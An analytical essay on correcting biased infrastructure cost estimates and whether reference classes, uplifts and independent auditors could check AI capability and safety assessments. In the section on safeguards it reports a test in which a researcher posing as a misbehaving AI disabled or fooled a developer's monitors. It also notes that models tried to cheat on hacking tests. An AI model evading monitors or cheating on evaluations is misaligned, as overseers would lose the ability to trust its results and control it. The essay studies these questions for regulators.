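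The team also expected optimism bias to be close to zero once it signed the contracts, because they would pass risks to the builders. But Mott MacDonald had attributed only 2% of past optimism bias to procurement. When Transport Scotland, the national agency, said that an earlier allowance of 12% looked optimistic for a rail project, the team and the council replied that their procurement approach gave the tram a different risk profile.

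The tram cost 52% more than estimated, in real terms. On the 2004 rail curve, about 30% of projects did at least that badly, so the overrun was worse than most but not rare. The line that opened in 2014 was also shorter than planned, stopping before Newhaven. If the team had used the uplift for a 20% risk of overrun, its budget would have exceeded the committed funding by about £160 million, and the council would have had to find more money, shorten the line or drop it before construction.

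Flyvbjerg gave evidence under oath, and the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Public Hearing Transcript for Witness Bent Flyvbjerg 22 March 2018* (2018) shows that his report listed the 2004 guidance among his past work. He was therefore judging a team that had not used his own method, and he knew how the project had ended. But the arithmetic about the allowance does not depend on his opinion, and the team had access to the 2004 figures at the time. He and Budzier thought optimism had entered through the risk analysis, and they did not accuse the team of deceit. They also thought the team had handled risk much as similar projects had. If so, other sponsors may not have applied the uplift either.

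### Whether overruns fell

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) is the most direct study of whether the rules worked. It covers 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. The projects overran by 5% on average, compared with the 38% that Mott MacDonald had found, and Park concludes that reference-class forecasting succeeded as promised.

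Several differences between the two samples could explain much of that fall. Mott MacDonald's 50 projects included buildings and IT systems, which can overrun badly, whereas 35 of Park's 39 were roads. According to Flyvbjerg, Mott MacDonald also measured most overruns from an early outline of the business case. Park measured them from the investment decision, after engineers had fully designed the project. As the Swedish projects showed, a later baseline alone can make an overrun look much smaller.

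Privately financed projects offer a rough check on this, because Mott MacDonald did use the final business case as the baseline for them. Their average overrun was 1% before the reform and 9% after it. Park suggests that private investors had little reason to misrepresent costs, so there was nothing to correct. The samples, 11 projects before and 8 after, are too small to settle the matter, but they show no improvement where the baselines were closest.

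Park also counts contingency allowances as part of the budget. Suppose a road has a base estimate of £100 million and ends up costing £130 million. Without an uplift, the overrun is 30%. With a 25% uplift, the budget is £125 million and the overrun is 4%, although the road costs the same. A realistic budget helps ministers decide whether the road is worth £130 million, but a smaller overrun does not mean the base estimate was more honest.

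The sample leaves out projects that sponsors cancelled or had not finished by 2019, so it is more likely to miss projects in serious trouble, which are more likely to run late. It could not include High Speed 2, for example. It is also unclear when reference-class forecasting became compulsory. Park dates this to 2003, but by Flyvbjerg's account the Treasury required procedures against optimism bias that year, and the transport department made reference-class forecasting an integral part of appraisal in 2006. Some sponsors, such as Edinburgh's, did not apply the rules as written.

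Park's comparison with the United States is more persuasive because it uses projects from the same years. British sponsors budgeted for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of the projects did. American sponsors, who relied on computer simulations like Edinburgh's, aimed for 70%, but only 53% of their 68 projects stayed within budget. Average overruns against the actual budgets were similar, at 5% and 8%. The British advantage appears once Park raises the British budgets to the American level of caution, but for roads alone the difference is then not statistically significant by the usual standard. The countries differ in many other ways, though Flyvbjerg had found no significant difference before the reform between British roads and a mixed group of Danish, Swedish and American ones.

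The result also bears on a disagreement between the method's originators. Flyvbjerg had written that the method has little potential where political pressure is the main cause of bad forecasts. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should also work against deliberately biased forecasts, because it relies directly on past results, as long as an independent agency does the checking. Park agrees with Kahneman, but the study does not measure how much deliberate bias there was in either country, so it cannot show that the uplift overcame that bias.

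The department's own evidence for rail is similar to Park's. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note*, which accompanied a study published in 2017, reports that costs rose by only 7% on average once planners had included uplifts and contingencies. This suggests that the budgets were about the right size, but it doesn't show whether sponsors' underlying estimates had improved.

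*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found the evidence generally favourable but mixed. Many of the favourable studies apply an uplift to finished projects and ask whether it would have brought the estimate closer to the final cost. In one such study, of 420 public buildings in Turkey, it would have. These tests are useful for checking the statistics, but they can't show how sponsors respond to uplifts, because the people who made those estimates did not know that anyone would correct them.

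One of the less favourable studies in the review, by Themsen, followed a large Danish public project over several years and found that reference-class forecasting had not made its cost estimates more accurate. Themsen's explanation was that the people who supplied the estimates had interests of their own and bargained over the correction as well as the estimates. The study covers a single case, but it includes direct observation of the process, which the statistical studies lack. Another study, of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, found that uplifts would have stopped some dams that lost money but also some that proved worthwhile, with no overall economic gain.

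A before-and-after comparison could be more informative if governments published the base estimate and the uplift separately. If final costs moved closer to the base estimates after the reform, sponsors would have become more realistic. If they moved further away while projects stayed within budget, sponsors would have been relying on the uplift or lowering their estimates to offset it.

### How a sponsor can defeat an uplift

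An uplift multiplies the sponsor's base estimate, so the simplest way around it is to submit a lower estimate. Suppose an honest base estimate for a railway is £100 million, which a 57% uplift raises to £157 million, but the sponsor thinks ministers will approve no more than £126 million. The sponsor can instead submit a base estimate of £80 million, which the uplift raises to just under £126 million. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several researchers who warn of this.

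Adding new projects to the reference class would eventually correct for deliberately lowered estimates, but it would also inflate honest sponsors' budgets. If every sponsor cut its estimates by 20%, the ratios of actual to estimated cost would rise by a quarter, and the uplift of 57% would become 96%. A sponsor that submitted an honest estimate of £100 million would then get a budget of £196 million, and would have a strong reason to start cutting too. It is better to check the base estimate itself. Britain's Ministry of Defence has an independent service that assesses all its project cost estimates, and a reviewer can also compare the cost per kilometre with that of finished lines. A financial penalty also helps. Flyvbjerg cites British rules under which a local authority paid half of an overrun within the approved estimate and all of any cost above it.

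A sponsor can also choose a convenient class, as the Edinburgh team did when it grouped a tram with three roads. Such choices are hard for a reviewer to judge because some of them are reasonable. Cantarelli and colleagues report that forecasts become more accurate when the past projects closely resemble the new one. But each extra condition leaves fewer projects to learn from, and a sponsor can present almost any narrowing as a search for better matches. The funder should therefore fix the class before it sees the estimate and use statistical tests to decide which projects belong. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that light rail overruns were statistically similar to those of other railways, so a tram sponsor that insisted on a trams-only class would discard useful data. If a sponsor still wants a different class, the funder can publish both results and ask the sponsor to explain the difference.

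Claims of better risk management are harder to refuse, because under the Green Book appraisers were supposed to reduce the uplift as they grew more confident in the costs and as sponsors dealt with particular risks. Some of those claims will be true, but a risk register with 237 entries is evidence only that a team has thought about its risks. Nobody can tell whether the team has controlled them until construction. Flyvbjerg would allow a reduction only on firm evidence, such as audits of finished projects that used the same precautions. For a project already under way, he suggests a fixed rule under which a sponsor that has spent half the budget keeps half the uplift, so 57% becomes 28.5%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier add that a funder should normally count an untried type of contract as an extra risk.

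Under a strict rule of this kind, a careful sponsor gets no credit for spending on surveys or safer designs. Flyvbjerg allows an exception where the precautions show up in the base estimate, for instance as a higher cost per kilometre than on earlier lines. This is a good test because a sponsor that lowered its estimate to win approval would fail it.

Finally, a project team may treat the uplift as money to spend. Suppose a station would have cost £120 million under a tight budget, but the team receives £140 million and spends £138 million. The official record shows a project delivered within budget, although the public has paid £18 million more than necessary. Flyvbjerg warned in 2004 that projects tend to use the budgets available to them.

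The usual remedy is to have someone other than the project manager hold the reserve. For a railway with a base estimate of £100 million, the project manager might control the £100 million, the sponsor another £40 million and the Treasury a further £17 million, with each release requiring a written reason. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a layered arrangement like this that Flyvbjerg and two colleagues proposed. It works only if the people holding the reserve can say no, which is difficult when a half-built tunnel needs more money. Contractors may also raise their prices if they know how large the reserve is. A government can limit that by publishing the total when it seeks approval but keeping the split between contracts private until it has signed them.

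The funder may reduce the uplift. Cantarelli and colleagues doubt that many governments would accept a railway's budget rising from $1 billion to $1.68 billion after the engineers had finished their estimate, and they expect the parties to negotiate. They ask whether a compromise of 20% or 30% would be the worst of both worlds, since it could encourage loose spending without covering a typical rail overrun. A funder can make such a compromise harder by choosing the acceptable risk of an overrun before it knows the price, and by publishing the remaining risk if it later accepts a smaller uplift.

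## Whether reference classes and uplifts would work for AI assessments

A railway eventually has final accounts, and the uplifts for railways depend on them. An AI evaluation has nothing equivalent, so a regulator that wanted to correct developers' reports in the same way would first have to decide what counts as the outcome. The method needs five things:

1. A recorded estimate that nobody can change later, with the conditions under which the assessor made it.
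2. A later outcome in the same unit.
3. Someone other than the client to measure that outcome.
4. Enough comparable cases to show how widely the errors vary.
5. Errors that stay stable, so that past cases are a guide to the next one.

Four quantities that appear in AI assessments meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Quantity | Recorded estimate | Later outcome in the same unit | Outside measurement | Comparable cases | Stable errors |
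|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | Usually | Yes, if testers agree what counts as a full test | Yes, while the model is available | Dozens | No |
| Forecast of when a capability arrives | Yes, if precise | Yes, after a wait | Usually | Dozens, mostly about benchmarks | Doubtful |
| Claim that a safeguard holds | Often vague | Only if it breaks | Needs the company's permission | Few | Unknown |
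| Probability of catastrophe | Sometimes | No | No | None | Unknown |

### Models that testers measured twice

Capability scores come closest to meeting the conditions because a tester can run the same model again, which isn't possible with a project such as a tunnel. METR has done this with its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026, after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and changing its testing software, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which gives old and new estimates for seven models. Five estimates rose by between 7% and 55%, and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The median change was an 11% rise.

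The figures are too noisy to support even an uplift of 11%, which would be small by the standards of railways. When METR ran five models on the old tasks with the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell by about a third and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by about a third. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks can often move a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. METR also acknowledges that the new tasks changed the unit slightly. The seven pairs therefore show a lot of scatter and no clear bias, although the horizons that rose were those of the five newer models.

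Much larger errors appear when a tester gives a model more computing power. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time. *More compute, more capability* reports a length of roughly 2 hours when each attempt could use 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours when it could use 50 million. The second figure is seven times the first, a ratio that no type of public works project comes near.

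Other subjects gave very different results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with much more inference compute than usual.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
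| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

A correction taken from the mathematics results would be far too large for the medical ones. Even within mathematics, the gains varied between models by almost as much as the average gain, and the researchers used only 12 FrontierMath problems. The starting point also matters, as it did for Swedish roads. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the token budget rises from 1 million to 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues started from the top of the usual range and found almost no gain.

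These tests are also designed so that errors can only raise the result. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit many answers and counted the task as solved if any of them was right, so extra computing could never lower a score. In half the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 points without it. The larger figure is too high for users who cannot check the model's answers.

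First scores can be too high. Epoch AI's result for o3 on FrontierMath was about two-fifths of the one OpenAI had announced, though the test conditions differed. Cheating can also inflate scores. AISI found that every model in one analysis of its hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat, and a tester who misses a successful attempt will record a success the model did not earn.

A capability score also has no natural final value. All six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at the largest budget, as were all ten tested on a set of hacking tasks. Regulators would therefore need a convention, such as the best score an outside tester obtains within six months under a stated spending limit. The limit should reflect the threat, because a government can spend more on an attack than a teenager can.

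### An invented correction

Suppose a regulator has ten past reports on dangerous capabilities, and an independent tester later repeated each evaluation with more time and computing power. Dividing each later score by the original gives these invented ratios: 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.0. If the regulator had multiplied each original score by 1.6, the result would have equalled or exceeded the later score in eight of the ten cases.

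A developer now reports that its model succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time. Multiplying by 1.6 gives 32%, which would require extra safeguards if the developer's policy sets the threshold at 30%. A regulator that wanted a central estimate would instead multiply by 1.25, the middle of the ten ratios, and get 25%, which would not require them. Like a funder of railways, the regulator should therefore decide how cautious to be before it sees the score. If the new report resembled the one with a ratio of 0.9, the true figure would be 18%, and the cautious correction would make the developer add safeguards it did not need.

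Even after the cautious correction, there is a 3 in 11 chance that the better test would give a result above 32%, the same chance that the correction left for the ten tram lines.

Multiplying a percentage stops working as scores rise. A reported 70% would become 112%, which is impossible. The usual remedy is to work with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If *p* is the reported success rate and *k* is the correction to the odds, then

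odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

corrected rate = (*k* × odds) / (1 + *k* × odds)

The regulator needs both scores from each past report to calculate *k*, because a ratio of 1.6 is a different change in odds for a model that started at 5% than for one that started at 50%. If all ten first scores were 20%, the odds for the eighth report rose from 0.25 to 0.47, so *k* is 1.88.

| Reported success rate | Multiplied by 1.6 | Odds multiplied by 1.88 |
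|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 9% |
| 20% | 32% | 32% |
| 50% | 80% | 65% |
| 70% | 112% | 81% |
| 90% | 144% | 94% |

Using odds also leads to the same result whether a report counts successes or failures, which helps when one developer reports how many attacks succeed and another reports how many its safeguard blocks. Real gaps can be larger than the invented one. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. The score rose by a factor of 1.9 and the odds by a factor of 3.3. Multiplying a score of 60% by 1.9 would give 113%, while multiplying its odds by 3.3 would give a score of 83%.

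Neither method can correct a score of zero, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. This problem arises in practice when testing for dangerous abilities. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A regulator can instead start from the highest success rate that is consistent with the result. If a model fails 50 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 6%, since a model with that rate would fail all 50 roughly one time in twenty. Multiplying the odds by 1.88 then gives a rate of about 11%.

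Time horizons have no ceiling, so they can be corrected with ordinary ratios. But the past cases used to set the correction must involve the same kind of re-test. A correction factor of 1.29 would cover six of METR's seven pairs, but it would have raised AISI's 2 hours only to about 2 hours 35 minutes, far below the 14 hours measured with the larger budget.

### Forecasts checked against events

Unlike a capability score, a forecast of when a capability will arrive can be checked once the forecast date has passed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, with what had happened by the end of 2025.

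| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% | 0.92 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% | 1.32 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 1.21 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.90 |
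| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 0.31 |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole and needed little correction. Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high, and it did. But OpenAI decides those ratings, so this outcome doesn't meet the condition that someone other than the client measure it. A question about persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April.

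Older forecasts had a clearer bias. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, a mix of experts and "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting contests, about threats to humanity. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The same people were too hopeful about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

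A regulator with those results might have decided to speed up every AI forecast. That would have made the error worse for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario, found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, though OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. Cotra similarly reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her 2025 forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

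The size of the error can also change as forecasters learn. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Steinhardt in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress at first. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved but superforecasters had not. A correction based on the first year would have been too strong for the researchers' second-year forecasts, so each type of forecaster needs a separate record.

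AI 2027 shows why the original estimate has to be on file. Coding ability, as measured by METR, rose at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory in the scenario's underlying model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph the group had shared, which contained an error. A client that could choose between the two afterwards could make the forecast look either nearly right or much too fast.

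An error in a trend estimate carries over into every forecast that relies on it. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's later finding that the doubling time was about half that, which AISI gives elsewhere as 4.7 months. Over a year, task length grows 2.8 times with an 8-month doubling time and 5.9 times with a 4.7-month one, so a one-year forecast based on the first estimate would be too low by about half. AISI then found that two newer models had significantly outperformed even the faster trend.

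Forecasters often revise predictions about more distant events long before the outcomes are known. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for an AI that could replace all of a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The revision shows how uncertain the first date was, but not whether the second is more accurate. Questions that resolve sooner are more useful for a reference class. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, experts on another panel expected the best model's time horizon, at 80% reliability, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

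### Safeguards and catastrophes

A developer may claim that its monitoring would catch an AI agent that tried to do serious harm. Events can disprove this claim but never confirm it, because a monitor that nobody has beaten may not have faced a determined attacker.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one of the few outside tests. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they rely on written reasoning for hard tasks. So the monitors failed against a person who could plan in private but would probably have worked against the AI they were built for. Whether this counts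 as a broken safeguard depends on exactly what the developer had claimed.

Developers could state such claims in advance so that they could be counted, for instance that no outside team will get past a given monitor within 100 hours. Suppose testers broke 6 of 20 such claims. The regulator would then start from a 30% chance that the next claim is false, however confident the developer sounds, and adjust that if the safeguard differed in some important way from the other 20. It would not need to apply an uplift. Every test would have to allow the same number of hours, because a company that gave testers only ten would build up a better record with the same monitors. No public record of this kind exists yet. Companies also usually fix the faults that testers find, so past failures may not predict future ones very well.

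The method fails completely for probabilities of catastrophe. If each leading company independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, outsiders would need to observe about 300 company-years to have a 95% chance of seeing one. With five companies, that would take 60 years, and the first data point could be the disaster that the assessment was supposed to prevent. Cotra adds that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI even over a few months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve themselves will suddenly become much more powerful.

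The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term forecasting accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk, based on the 38 questions from its 2022 study whose answers are known. Trusting the people whose short-term forecasts came true would therefore probably do little to settle disagreements about long-term risk.

It would be better to correct the parts of a risk argument that people can observe. If an assessor's conclusion depends on how often agents exceed their instructions and how often monitors miss it, testers can check both rates and build a record of errors. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from those rates remains a judgement. A government that still wants a margin of safety could, say, treat every stated probability as ten times higher, but it should tell readers that it chose the multiplier rather than deriving it from a reference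 class.

### Fast change and small classes

The newest models also gain the most from extra computing, so an uplift based on last year's models will tend to be too small. AISI found that the trend in hacking ability over the past year was about 60% steeper when it allowed models 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. The academic literature is a poor source of up-to-date cases. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of more than 12,000 papers, found that the typical paper tested a model that scored about 10 points lower on an index of general capability than the best one available.

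Regulators could address some of this by using only recent cases and giving each correction an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits, because they say an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. A correction that worked this way would lapse when a new model was released.

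Evaluators could also estimate the error from the model's own results, which requires no data on past models. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on its hacking tasks by about the same number of percentage points. If a model scored 20% with 2 million tokens and 24% with 4 million, and the pattern continued, it would score about 39% with 50 million. AISI is still developing methods of this kind, and the pattern may not hold in other subjects.

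Running the larger test may be better still. In AISI's tests with the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,600, which is little for a developer. Harder tasks cost more. One recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a piece of software. An assessor who can afford the full test does not need an uplift for insufficient computing. The uplift is most useful when the developer has allowed only a few days or a small budget, and publishing a large uplift for rushed tests would give developers a reason to allow more time and money.

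The small number of cases limits how cautious a correction can be. With *n* comparable cases, the chance that the next error is larger than all of them is 1/(*n* + 1). With METR's seven pairs, even a correction based on the largest error would have a 12.5% chance of being too small, and a regulator that wanted 5% would need 19 cases. Pooling cases from different developers would help, as pooling countries did for railways. But thirty scores from six models count as fewer than thirty independent cases, because a weakness in one testing set-up affects all of them. Old models also become unavailable, which is partly why METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier data. Developers could fix that cheaply by keeping retired models accessible to outside testers.

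### When clients want opposite errors

The Treasury knows which way to correct a railway's cost estimate, but the right direction for an AI score depends on its use, because developers want low scores for their safety policies and high ones for their advertising. Suppose five safety reports each have a later-to-first ratio of 1.5 and five advertised scores each have a ratio of 0.67. The errors cancel, so the central correction for the combined class is no change, even though every report was badly wrong. The cautious correction, which covers eight of the ten, is to multiply by 1.5. That would turn an advertised 60% into 90%, when the true figure was 40%.

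The regulator can put safety reports and advertised scores in separate classes and use the record to determine the direction of each correction. It should not assume the direction, because developers do not always behave as their incentives suggest. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed, many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these might attract scrutiny. Partly for that reason, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

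Separate reference classes for safety and advertising would each contain fewer cases, which would worsen the shortage. Developers also often use the same score for both purposes. When they do, the regulator could apply the safety correction when it checks the score against a threshold and the advertising correction when it checks a claim to customers. Both corrections would start from the same published score, so a developer that lowered it to pass the threshold would also have to advertise the lower score.

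## Changing who chooses and pays the assessor

An uplift corrects a report after the client has influenced it. A government can also try to remove the influence by no longer letting the client choose or pay the assessor. The strongest test of this idea was a two-year experiment in factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

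### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private firm, whose staff are supposed to visit three times and measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. On paper the safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report.

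Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the ordinary system and changed four things for the other 233:

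1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
3. They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were the back-checks.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

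Near the end, the researchers also back-checked a sample of factories under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 41% were. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a factory passes without looking suspiciously clean.

| Measure | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
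|---|---|---|
| Reported particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings within the limit, all pollutants: audits minus back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average reported pollution minus back-check (standard deviations) | −0.30 | −0.09 |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. For one common measure of water pollution, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit.

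The factories with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest audit therefore seems to change behaviour mainly where the regulator is likely to act on it. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the average, and the reduction shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of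 readings count for less.

### Which of the changes mattered

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm reported higher pollution at factories assigned to it than at factories that had hired it, so the reform's effect did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. In terms of the shading condition, a lenient report no longer improved an auditor's chance of future work and was more likely to be discovered.

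The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package and there were too few factories to test the parts separately. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories, despite a downward trend. This suggests that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at factories under the ordinary system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those audits too.

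Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without checks, auditors can take higher pay without doing better work. If factories can still choose their auditors, back-checks do little because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the cost of the measurements. The economic reasoning is convincing, but a regulator that adopted only one part would be relying on that reasoning rather than on the experiment.

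The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They estimate a cost of about $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### Home appraisals after 2009

American mortgage lenders tried a weaker reform. Before lending, they have an appraiser estimate what the home is worth. The buyer, the seller and the estate agent all want that estimate to reach the agreed price. So does a lender that plans to sell the loan and will not bear the loss if the borrower defaults. In a 1993 sample, only about 5% of appraisals came in below the price, and about 30% matched it exactly. The appraisals clustered at the price much as the Gujarat readings clustered just under the limit.

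The Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which took effect on 1 May 2009, resulted from a New York lawsuit over appraisals for the lender Washington Mutual. The lender had threatened to stop using a company that supplied it with appraisers, and the company responded with a list of "proven accepted" appraisers. Under the code, the lender or its agent still chose and paid the appraiser, but the staff who made loans could not take part, and nobody with an interest in the deal could try to influence the appraisal. The code covered loans that the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, which made up most of the market. Congress replaced it in 2010 but kept several of its provisions.

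*The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (Ding and Nakamura, 2015) compared mortgage applications covered by the code with others from the same period. Inflated valuations became less common, although they were still too high on average. Appraisals below the agreed price became at least 2.1 percentage points more common. The share of buyers whom lenders rejected because the home was worth too little also rose by 1.2 points, against a rate of 5.6% in the comparison group. Ding and Nakamura think the code may have worsened a fall in house prices that had already begun.

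Some of the additional low appraisals may have been correct, since the agreed price can be too high. But the code also led many lenders to hand the work to appraisal management companies, intermediaries of the kind that Washington Mutual had put under pressure, and this probably did reduce quality. These companies usually paid appraisers less and sometimes sent people who did not know the area. In Gujarat the researchers raised the fee to cover the work, whereas this reform seems to have lowered it for many appraisers.

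An AI company could copy the code by keeping its product managers away from the team that hires evaluators. That would cost little, and the mortgage results suggest it might help somewhat, but the company would still choose and pay the evaluators. The increase in low appraisals also shows why errors in both directions need to be counted. An evaluator who gets into trouble only for missing dangers has a reason to exaggerate them, and a company may then hold back a safe model.

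### Paying into a pool

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each contribution would be between $10 million and $50 million, which they compare to the audit fees of large American companies.

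That may be too little for intensive work. Anthropic expects to put at least $1 billion over five years, or an average of at least $200 million a year, into its arrangement with Accenture. But much of that money is for building capacity, and an assessment costs less once the assessor has trained staff.

A pooled fund weakens the link between one client and one assessor, but if contributions are voluntary, it still depends on the clients as a group. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum should bring the founding companies together and supply the initial money, after which an independent nonprofit would run the fund. If four companies each paid $25 million voluntarily and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a quarter of its income, and its managers would know this when they next chose an assessor.

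A compulsory levy would be safer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, would charge large developers a fee to fund a federal register. Congress could extend that fee to pay for assessments. The Gujarat experiment offers little guidance on collecting a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves instead of collecting it from the factories.

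A fund also cannot buy access to a model that its developer refuses to share. Gujarat's factories had to let their auditors in because failing to submit an audit could lead to closure, although about 30% of them submitted none in a given year. A fund for AI assessments would need a similar legal right of access to models.

### Drawing lots among a few assessors

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations can run a difficult AI evaluation, and the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members. If four of them can test for biological risks and one of those four has a financial tie to the developer, only three are left in the draw.

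A draw between three assessors is still worthwhile, because the winner knows that a lenient report will not improve its chance in the next draw. The developer can still offer a job, free model use or other business, so a draw also needs rules against those rewards. With so few assessors, the same developer and assessor will also meet repeatedly, and a friendly relationship may develop even if neither chose it.

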